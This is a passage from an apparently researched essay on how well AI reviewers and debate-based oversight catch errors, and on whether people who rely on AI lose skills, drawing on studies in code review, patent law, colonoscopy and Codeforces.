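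Carro and colleagues' participants improved significantly after a debate, but they started below chance. With about 100 people in each condition, their final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. When the researchers combined group members' answers and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further benefit.

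None of these experiments included experts as a comparison group, so the results can't show how far the help closed the gap between laypeople and experts. Experts did help to prepare or verify Recchia and colleagues' questions, and the COVID-19 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. Another limitation is that the judges were further from expertise than most junior reviewers. A new programmer knows far more about code than these participants knew about Lojban, and may be better able to use a critique.

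In a controlled study cited by Yang, He and colleagues (2026) in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, AI-written reviews changed where expert developers looked. The developers found additional minor issues but no additional serious ones, and they didn't save any time.

### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when criticism works, using weaker models instead of people as judges. One model attempted a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and the judge decided whether the solution was right. Because the judge could see the whole problem and solution, the test is more relevant to review than several earlier experiments, in which debate helped mainly by revealing parts of a text hidden from the judge.

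Judges were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with debate than with consultancy in three of five pairings of models. In those three, they accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Debate made no difference in the other two.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost no benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and no people took part.

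Carro and colleagues also tried weaker models as judges, with mixed results. After a debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models aren't quite comparable with people, because they knew most of the answers beforehand and had less to correct. The researchers therefore instructed some models to start from a false belief. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%.

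### AI as the only reviewer

If AI does the whole review, nobody has to judge between arguments, but someone has to trust the AI's verdict. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, tested two AI verifiers on dossiers of evidence that a change to a computer network had worked. Six dossiers were sound. The researchers altered copies of them to make 24 more, each with one visible defect:

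- an out-of-date record of the network's state;
- output attributed to a command that the plan didn't include;
- an observation that a later one contradicted;
- a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a device.

Both verifiers accepted every dossier, including all 24 altered ones, and gave the same answers each time they repeated the test. A simple program that applied fixed rules accepted the six sound dossiers and rejected the other 24.

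The comparison favors the program, because the researchers wrote its rules for exactly those four kinds of defect, and it would have missed any other kind. The verifiers, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, also weren't OpenAI's strongest models. Still, the result supports writing a rule for any defect that experts can define in advance.

Stronger models have similar trouble with finished code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked agents whether pieces of code were correct, and the agents were right 53% of the time. The agents' own tests helped little, because they tended to miss the mistakes in the code.

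Coding agents' mistakes carry over into later work. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before. On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code. When agents were told that a request had failed and given one chance to repair the code, they completed 59%. The message didn't say what was wrong, but it was based on hidden tests that human developers had written for their own projects, so the agents were still relying on the developers' knowledge of what the code should do.

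### Shared blind spots

An AI reviewer is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the work. Suppose an agent leaves ten errors in its code and the reviewer normally catches 80% of errors, so two should remain. If the errors come from false beliefs that the reviewer shares, the reviewer might catch only two and leave eight. Claude showed such a belief in Zietsman's experiments when it stated the swapped fuel times as the official rule. An agent with that belief would have written the error, and Claude would have approved it.

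Errors that tend to occur together like this are called correlated errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI reviewers, some of them the same model with different settings. The best reviewer found 71 errors and the worst found 30. If their misses had been unrelated, all eleven would have missed the same error only about once in 6,500 cases, but they all missed seven of the 100.

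All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and none of the AI reviewers mentioned its absence. However, some errors may be hard for anyone to notice, and Litvak didn't test human reviewers.

Using different models helps. Litvak's reviewers together found 93 errors, while running the same model three times found no additional ones. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) seeded 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors between them, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not significant, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer.

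The reviewer's ability also matters in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026). Programs written by GPT-5.5 passed their tests 71.6% of the time without review, 84.5% after GPT-5.5 reviewed its own draft, and 89.7% after Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed it. Self-review therefore gave most of the gain, despite any blind spots that carried over from writing to reviewing. When Claude wrote the program, no reviewer improved the result, and some reviews led to a working draft being replaced by a broken one.

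Better models might not solve this, because models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase, according to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). The paper also reports that AI judges favor models similar to themselves. Song cites a finding that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

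Human experts can share mistakes too. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 specialists predicted which version of a web page would do better in a trial. They were right 48.5% of the time, and they agreed with each other so often that their opinions counted for only about as much as two independent ones. Sixteen votes by AI models also counted for about two. Adding reviewers, human or AI, does little to protect against mistakes when they all rely on the same rule of thumb.

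### What AI reviewers find that people miss

The best evidence for AI review comes from bugs that people missed. Chenyang Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each with a bug that developers later confirmed. Human reviewers had found some of these bugs before the change was merged, while others were found only afterwards. Review agents examined each change without being told that it contained a bug, and an agent succeeded if one of its first five comments identified the bug.

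The best agent, which ran Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that reviewers had missed and people found only after the change was merged. The best overall score rose from 47.7% in February 2026 to 71.9% in July.

The agents did much worse on private code from a large company, where some scores were about 25% lower. Chenyang Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to bugs that a reviewer can't recognise without knowing more about the project than the change shows. The agents missed some bugs in open-source code for a similar reason, and others because they relied on a misleading comment or description.

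AI reviewers also compare well with scientists. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with real experts, which the debate experiments don't do. In the study, 45 scientists judged whether each of 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, mostly from *Nature Communications*, was correct, important and supported by evidence. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from AI agents. For GPT-5.2, 60.0% of criticisms met all three standards, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper.

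GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct less often than those of the best human reviewers (86.2% against 92.3%), but its correct criticisms were more often important. A limit of five criticisms per paper may have helped it by letting it leave out weaker points. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in the human reviews, and 82% of those were correct. One of the AI reviewers' most common weaknesses was limited knowledge of the methodological conventions of particular subfields. AI reviewers also repeated one another's criticisms much more than human reviewers did, with an overlap of 21% against 3%.

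Companies report benefits in everyday use. After Anthropic introduced a team of review agents for its own code, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% (InfoQ, 2026). *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Anthropic was describing its own product, and engineers may have ignored doubtful findings without marking them. A person still decides whether to approve each change.

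Other results look far worse for AI. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied reviews of instruction files, which tell agents how to behave in a software project. Three AI reviewers found only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns that people had raised. They tended to miss instructions that were false, out of date or unnecessary, problems that no software test would reveal. However, a reviewer can miss the concerns people raised and still make good comments. In *PROBE* (2026), agents searched whole projects for bugs and found at most 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed, but those they reported were generally real.

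These results are easier to reconcile if finding faults and approving work are separate tasks. Chenyang Yang and colleagues gave agents code that always contained a bug and didn't penalise false alarms, so a reviewer could score well by making five complaints about every change, without being able to tell which changes were safe. When Cuadron and Gupta asked agents to make that judgement, they did little better than chance. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), AI reviewers of chip-design code rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct work. So far, AI seems better suited to adding findings to a human review than to giving final approval.

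### If people stop reviewing code

Kirill Skrygan, chief executive of the programming-tools company JetBrains, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The end of manual code review?*, that in two years hardly any engineering organisation would still have people reviewing code by hand. Agents can now write in minutes a feature that might have taken a developer days, so review takes up more of the work. Skrygan expects companies to run "software factories", in which agents based on different models check each other's work to avoid groupthink. Some teams at JetBrains already work in a similar way.

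Companies would like to stop reading code because agents work so fast, but that speed isn't evidence that they can stop safely. Using different models has some experimental support, though models from three companies and two commercial review tools missed Litvak's seven omissions. AI's rapid improvement at finding bugs is better evidence for Skrygan's prediction, and at that rate it could improve a lot in two years. It is less clear that agents will learn the unwritten rules of a private project, which they can't find in public code.

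Skrygan proposes that people write those rules down. Engineers would specify how the software must behave, including which components may not store information between requests, and agents would have to comply. "What cannot be done automatically is keeping these invariants and guardrails," Skrygan said. If this worked, a company might need far fewer experts, but they would have to foresee problems that a reviewer now notices only when looking at the code.

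Somebody would also have to check the AI reviewers. Litvak started with psychology because Litvak knew that field best, and says counting false alarms would require experts to examine each reported fault. Half of the test cases used by Chenyang Yang and colleagues came from human reviewers' comments. If people stopped reviewing, researchers could still use bugs that users report, but they would lose a record of the faults that experts catch before anyone is harmed.

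An AI reviewer can't settle some disagreements by checking facts. At JetBrains, an agent once received contradictory instructions from two employees and asked them to resolve the contradiction before it continued. A reviewer who knew the business might have known which instruction was right, but would probably have gained that knowledge of the business from years of working on the product.

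## Experiments on learning while AI does the task

Researchers can run small tests of the second link, the claim that people learn to check work by doing it, although no experiment can reproduce years of work on a product. They randomly assign participants to do an unfamiliar task with or without AI help, then test everyone without AI. If people learn mainly by doing, those who had help should do worse on the test.

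The help in these experiments came from chat assistants, writing tools or, in one case, a simulation. None of the experiments involved an agent working alone.

### Learning a new library

The most relevant experiment is the 35-minute programming task mentioned earlier, because its quiz covered skills that reviewers use. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least weekly but had never used Trio. Trio is a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing asynchronous programs, which do other work while they wait for something slow, such as a download.

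Participants wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant, running GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution if asked. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as they could and said that a quiz would follow.

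The quiz covered debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because syntax errors would have affected the scores, and people can easily fix such errors with AI or a web search.

According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the gap is large, at about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.74), which measures how much scores vary from person to person. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this big would occur in about one experiment in a hundred (p = 0.01).

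In return, the AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. But everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The groups differed most on the debugging questions and least on code reading. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, but they have a plausible explanation. Participants without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those with AI, and had to fix them alone. One common mistake with Trio is to give it the result of calling a function when it expects the function itself. Fixing that mistake requires finding out how Trio starts its tasks, which someone who pastes in a correct solution never has to think about. Time spent typing seems to matter less, since people who typed the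 assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it.

Nobody took the quiz before the task, so the scores don't show how much either group learned. About three-quarters of the participants had used Python's standard library for asynchronous programs and could probably have answered some of the questions beforehand. If both groups would have averaged 30% before the task, the AI group gained 20 percentage points and the other group gained 37, so using AI reduced learning by almost half. If both would have averaged zero, it reduced learning by a quarter.

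Engineer's Codex's *AI Analysis* objects that the quiz favored the group without AI by leaving out code writing, where AI helps most. That matters little here, because a reviewer's job is to find faults in existing code. Its more serious objection is that people took the quiz straight after a short tutorial, with no follow-up weeks later. An engineer who learned less about Trio in half an hour might catch up after a week of using it at work, and Anthropic acknowledges that the experiment doesn't settle whether the quiz predicts long-term skill.

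The design also removed one way AI might help people learn. In early trials, participants had five tasks, and those with AI could finish more of them and so encounter more of Trio's concepts. Shen and Tamkin cut the number to two to make the comparison cleaner. At work, someone who finishes early usually starts on something else and may learn from that too.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years, and only four had been programming for less than four years. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. The result therefore applies to experienced programmers learning something new, and it's less clear whether it applies to people still learning to program.

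### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of people's screens and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Got code from the assistant, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Code with explanations | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
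| Conceptual questions | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Delegation | Left all the code to the assistant | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Growing reliance | Began with questions but ended up handing over all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeated debugging | Kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

Participants chose their own way of working, so the table can't show that one way teaches more than another, or that AI does no harm as long as people ask for explanations. Someone who already understood asynchronous programming would find it easier to ask a good conceptual question, and would probably have done well on the quiz anyway. Someone who was completely lost might ask the assistant for one repair after another, and then their poor understanding would have caused the pattern rather than resulted from it.

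The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, close to the 67% of the group without AI. But this compares the better half of one group with the whole of the other, and the better half of the group without AI must also have averaged more than 67%. The similar averages therefore don't show that careful users lost nothing.

The people in the first row came closest to reviewing, because they had finished code and tried to understand it. They scored 86%, but there were only two of them and they chose to work this way, so their result isn't enough to show that reviewing can replace some of the practice of doing. If a larger experiment assigned people to work this way and they still scored 86%, that would be good evidence.

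### Answers, hints and giving up

Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared different kinds of AI help in high school mathematics. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that, in this study, access to an ordinary ChatGPT interface raised students' grades on practice problems by 48% but lowered their grades on exams without AI by 17%. Students who had an AI tutor that gave hints also got higher practice grades, and their exam grades didn't fall.

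A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought ordinary ChatGPT was helping, and an employer who judges juniors by the work they hand in could make the same mistake. The tutor's result suggests that the harm comes from AI doing the step the student is supposed to practise. Agents usually do that step, since most people use them to get finished work. But the students were learning to solve problems, and the exams didn't test whether they could find mistakes in someone else's solution.

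In a more artificial experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied how tempting it was to use help. They gave 124 people puzzles that required putting six objects in order according to five rules. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which two of the three groups could request help, and then alone again. The help was simulated and always revealed the correct place of one object. Participants earned one point for each solved puzzle, and lost 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in the other.

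All three groups got faster with practice. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. One would expect this order if people learn by doing, but the evidence is weak because the difference between the group without help and the group with cheap help is significant only by a lenient standard (a one-sided test with p below 0.10).

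In the final phase, the groups were about equally accurate, but people who had received cheap help averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had received none. If AI had the same effect on reviewers, they would work more slowly but wouldn't miss more errors, and an employer could make up for the slower pace by hiring more reviewers.

Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help. How often they asked made no difference once the analysis accounted for that share. As with the six patterns, people chose how long to try, so the better puzzle-solvers may have been more willing to keep going.

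In randomised trials with 1,222 participants, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested people on mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, people performed better while they had AI, but afterwards they were less persistent and did worse on their own.

This matters for review because knowledge isn't enough if the reviewer doesn't look, and some of the experts Ma and colleagues watched didn't. It also makes the other experiments harder to interpret. People who do badly after losing an AI assistant may have learned less, or they may just be trying less hard, which, unlike missing knowledge, might correct itself within a day.

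### Three months of patent drafting

Only one of these experiments ended with a review of AI-written work. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American law firms for three months. They randomly chose 90 of the lawyers to receive an AI tool that could rewrite passages, suggest text and criticise a draft. The other 43 worked without it.

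According to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum, the lawyers wrote a patent draft after about ten days and another after about 90, and those in the AI group could use the tool for both. At the end, everyone also had to correct an AI-written fictional draft without using AI. The draft contained many errors of substance and style. In this kind of review, lawyers look for "patent profanity", words such as "must" and "essential" that can narrow a patent's protection. Like the 365-day divisor in the insurance code, these words look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the convention. Two lawyers from another firm marked each piece of work without knowing who had used AI.

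With the tool, the AI group wrote better drafts than the control group, by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after 90. Juniors, defined as lawyers with less than seven years' experience, gained more than seniors. In the review without AI, seniors who had used the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who hadn't. Juniors who had used it did no better on average than other juniors, but more of them did very well and more did badly. Autor told Fortune that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

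This only partly fits the second link. Autor thinks the seniors could learn from working with AI because they already understood the work, presumably from having done it. But the seniors got better at reviewing during three months in which AI did some of their drafting. They may have learned from checking the tool's suggestions every day. Or they may have become familiar with the mistakes AI tends to make, which would help them review an AI-written draft but perhaps not a colleague's. And on average, juniors who used AI were no worse at reviewing than juniors who didn't.

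The finding about juniors is very uncertain, because only 24 of them did the review, 17 from the AI group and seven from the control group. If scores are equally spread within the two groups, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is roughly 0.9 standard deviations either way. Juniors could have gained as much from AI as the seniors did, or lost as much, and the experiment would probably have missed it. The wider spread of their scores is also hard to interpret, because the control group's spread is based on only seven people.

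Calculated the same way, the margin for the 67 seniors is about 0.5, slightly more than their gain. Adjusting for other differences between the lawyers could narrow both margins.

The researchers had hoped for a larger experiment. The plan that Autor (2025) registered as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* allowed for up to 350 participants. It also included reviews near the beginning and at the end, to show how much each lawyer improved, but the researchers did only the final one. About a third of each group dropped out before it, so the dropouts don't obviously favor either group. Google made the tool, paid for the research and employed six of the seven authors, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the experiment, preferably with many more juniors.

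### When AI helps people learn

In other experiments, people learned more with AI. In *Coach not crutch* (2025), people who practised writing with AI improved more on a test a day later than those who practised without it, even though they put in less effort. Good examples may teach a lot in writing, because a learner can see at once how AI has tightened a clumsy paragraph and do the same next time.

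Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues expected law students to learn less if AI did their early research. They had some students use AI to draw together legal sources on an unfamiliar subject, and later asked them to apply the rules without it. Schwarcz reports in *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that these students did better on the later task than those who hadn't used AI early. Midwest Frontier AI points out that the other students could still use AI as a final editor, so the experiment compared early use with late use.

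These results needn't contradict Shen and Tamkin's. The law students got help with gathering the rules and then practised applying them, whereas many of the programmers got help with the problems the quiz covered. If that explains the difference, AI does the least harm to learning when it does the preparation and people do the part they need to learn. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the studies differ in many other ways.

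A junior who checks an agent's code is practising the skill reviewers need, but may not learn much if the code is nearly always right. In a field experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022), which Yao cites, recruiters with a high-quality AI tool paid less attention, deferred to it and stopped improving. Shen and Tamkin's participants seem to have learned by running into errors, and a junior who reviews a very good agent's work won't meet many. Exercises with deliberately planted errors could supply more.

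### Whether reviewers will need to work unaided

In all these experiments, participants lose access to AI before the final test, but future reviewers will presumably have it. A junior who can't debug Trio code alone may be able to do it well with a second AI system. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues, who found that consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it, and who compared AI to an "exoskeleton". If people always have access to AI, it may not matter that they are less capable without it.

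Yao answers that AI makes errors on tasks beyond its abilities, and that catching them takes human expertise. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but the hospital-coding error that all of Zietsman's AI reviewers missed gives it some support. AI reviewers are already good at finding ordinary bugs, and a junior with a good AI reviewer may soon be better at finding them than a senior without one.

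The objection is weaker for knowledge that isn't available to AI. If nobody has written down that one branch office never fills in dates, an AI system can't look it up. Someone who prepares the sales figures by hand every month is likely to find out eventually, but someone who only receives the agent's finished chart may not. None of these experiments tested that kind of learning. The participants were mostly learning things already available to AI, since Trio's rules are in its public documentation and school mathematics is in textbooks.

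A better test would follow newcomers for a year or more, with some doing the work themselves and others giving it to agents. It would then measure how well each group finds errors planted in agent-written work when they have the AI tools reviewers normally use.

Such an experiment would be hard to run, because people don't like working without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial, 35% of the participants told to work without it used it anyway. In the next trial, about a quarter did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers eventually switched to a different platform and checked recordings of participants' screens. Checking recordings is feasible for an hour of work, but not for a year.

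## Long-run records of skill among people who use AI

A year-long experiment on reviewers may not be feasible, but hospitals, websites and employers keep records of how people perform. Some of these show what people can do without AI after months or years of using it. They can reveal deskilling (the loss of an ability people once had) and slow learning. None of them covers people who review agents' work. The people in them mostly used detection software, chess computers and chat assistants.

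### Colonoscopies on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is how often they find at least one, because doctors with higher detection rates prevent more cancers.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that installed detection software in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor looks, so it isn't an agent. As part of a trial, it switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months afterwards, all done without AI. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies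 and had 28 years' experience on average, found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after. Given the margin of error, the fall could be anywhere between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

The date determined whether the software was on, so the doctors couldn't save it for difficult patients. But nobody randomised patients between the periods before and after the software was introduced. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more people from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Adenomas are rarer in younger people but more common in men. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. However, the researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they couldn't rule out that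 the later ones were healthier.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suspects that the doctors were tired. The number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. But these figures leave out screening examinations, which had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to settle the question.

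The results of examinations done with the software on are another reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. Randomised trials have found that this kind of software raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points on average. If the patients and the doctors' skill had stayed the same, the Polish rate should have risen to about 36%, but it was 25.3%, lower than before the software arrived. Either the doctors had become worse even with help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because using AI had already weakened the performance of doctors in the comparison groups. A change in the patients would explain much of the fall without any loss of skill.

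The fall was also uneven. About two-thirds of it came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, but very good results are often followed by more ordinary ones by chance alone. There was no sign that doctors missed more of the dangerous growths. They found advanced adenomas at the same rate as before and found eight cancers, up from six.

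Even if the fall was real, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose it in three months, and thinks the doctors may just have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when working without it. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole surface of the bowel. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors call their study "hypothesis-generating".

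### Later studies of colonoscopy

A Norwegian trial found no lasting effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before they had detection software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. In the table, "without AI again" means AI-free days for the Polish doctors, who still used the software on other days, and the period after the software was removed for the Norwegian doctors.

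| Study | Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. A moderate loss of skill could therefore have gone unnoticed, though probably not one as large as in Poland. The inexperienced doctors' results were better at the end than at the beginning, but the difference almost disappears after adjusting for which doctor performed each examination. The three with the lowest detection rates at the start performed 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase,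 which raised the group's average. The group also had well over a year of extra practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be real but temporary, appearing while doctors still use AI on other days and fading once they stop using it altogether. If so, reviewers who work with AI every day are closer to the Polish doctors. How each study measured detection may also matter, because the Norwegian trial did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, and the adenomas that the Polish doctors missed may have been mostly small.

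Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese hospital that had AI detection software in half its examination rooms for three years. In examinations without AI, doctors who were good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. But the patients in the two kinds of room may not have been comparable. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors found far more invasive cancers without the software, and suspected that it drew their attention to trivial growths. In the *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers report 31 cancers without the software and 16 with it, in equally large groups. They think the cancers were too large for the software to make much difference, so unmeasured differences between the patients are the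 likelier explanation. If they are right, such differences could also have hidden a decline in skill.

The doctors in these studies had already learned to perform colonoscopies. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three beginners who had trained with detection software with three who had trained without it. In the first 1,000 examinations each did alone after training, those who had trained with AI found adenomas 35.5% of the time and the others 30.3%. The AI-trained group also spent about a minute longer looking, perhaps because frequent alerts had taught them to look closely. The study covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, and the three in the AI group may have been more talented or more careful.

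### Practice patterns on Codeforces

Yao followed a much larger group over a longer period, tracking 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website where people practise on programming problems and compete for a chess-style rating. They can use AI while practising, and nobody supervises them during the site's contests. About a quarter of these users had also reached the finals of one of two international contests, one for teams of university students and the other for school pupils. Contestants have to qualify for these finals, which are supervised and held without AI.

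Codeforces doesn't record whether someone used AI, so Yao infers it from three signs:

- The user solves more problems at the first attempt.
- The user needs fewer attempts for each problem they solve.
- After a failed attempt, the user is less likely to try again within 30 minutes.

Someone programming without AI usually submits a program, learns that it fails, finds the bug and tries again. AI often produces a program that works the first time. When it doesn't, a user who didn't write the code may struggle to fix it quickly.

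Good programmers might also succeed at the first attempt, but users with higher ratings showed slightly less of this pattern before AI was available. Two other findings are better reasons to doubt the measure. Users didn't suddenly change how they practised when ChatGPT came out, and the difference between those who joined before AI coding tools were available and those who joined after was largest on fairly hard problems, where AI should have helped least. Yao therefore can't tell how much of the pattern comes from AI.

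Users' ratings rose by an average of 300 points from the years before ChatGPT to the years after it. Among users who hadn't reached the AI-free finals, those whose pattern was one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 points less. Among those who had reached the finals, the difference was about 4 points and could easily be chance.

Yao's explanation is that the same pattern can come from two ways of using AI. Some people let it solve the problem, while others use it for hints and explanations but still do the thinking. Suppose users with a weak pattern gain 300 points on average. Half of those with a strong pattern work through problems with AI and also gain 300, while the other half hand the problems over and gain 240. The strong-pattern users then average 270, so the pattern seems harmful. Now suppose only people who can solve problems alone get through the qualifying rounds. Those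 who handed the problems over fail, and the remaining strong-pattern users average 300. The difference disappears because the people who learned less have been removed, not because qualifying protected anyone from the effects of AI.

The contest results offer some support for this. Among university contestants who began competing after AI coding tools appeared, those whose practice had moved further towards the pattern were on teams that solved slightly more problems without AI (about 0.12 more, on an average of 4.8). The difference was not quite statistically significant, and it came from only 67 contestants. It was also measured in team scores, which included the work of two teammates.

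Other explanations are possible. Contestants often have coaches and carefully chosen exercises, which might protect them from bad habits. The comparison also includes only users who kept practising, and more of the contestants had dropped out. When Yao included almost everyone, contestants with a stronger pattern also gained significantly less. Among the other users, those who moved towards the pattern didn't clearly gain less than those who didn't, which doesn't fit well with the idea that switching to AI slowed them down. People who were going to improve slowly anyway may have been more likely to use AI.

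### Assessment without AI

Employers can no longer tell from finished work who has the skill, whether AI slows learning or just attracts slower learners. In Ma and colleagues' study, novices handed in more complete notebooks than experts did. Yao cites experiments by Cowgill and colleagues (2026) on hiring and start-up investment, in which evaluators selected people 4 to 9% less accurately when applicants had access to ChatGPT.

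Yao's remedy is to assess people without AI at some point, even if they may use it the rest of the time. A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has similarly suggested that students could use AI freely on assignments in courses whose main assessment prohibits it.

Programming contests test whether people can solve problems, not whether they can find faults in finished work, so an employer looking for reviewers shouldn't simply copy one. A better test would give applicants the contract and the insurance code that divides by 365, and ask whether the company should use the code. Applicants who normally ask an agent to check such code would have to find the mistake alone.

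The employer would also need to see how applicants review with AI, because a person can do well alone but still defer to a machine's wrong answer. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of work without it. Regular checks would also be useful for reviewers, since a test at hiring can't detect a later loss of skill; the Polish doctors, for example, would presumably have passed any test in the autumn of 2021.

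Better selection doesn't increase the number of competent reviewers. Suppose five companies each need ten reviewers, and only 20 of the 100 applicants can find serious errors. A company with a good test can fill its ten places with competent people, but the five companies together will still be 30 short. Tests could increase the supply only if expecting one made people practise more, and Yao's data can't show whether it does.

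### When the work leaves no room for practice

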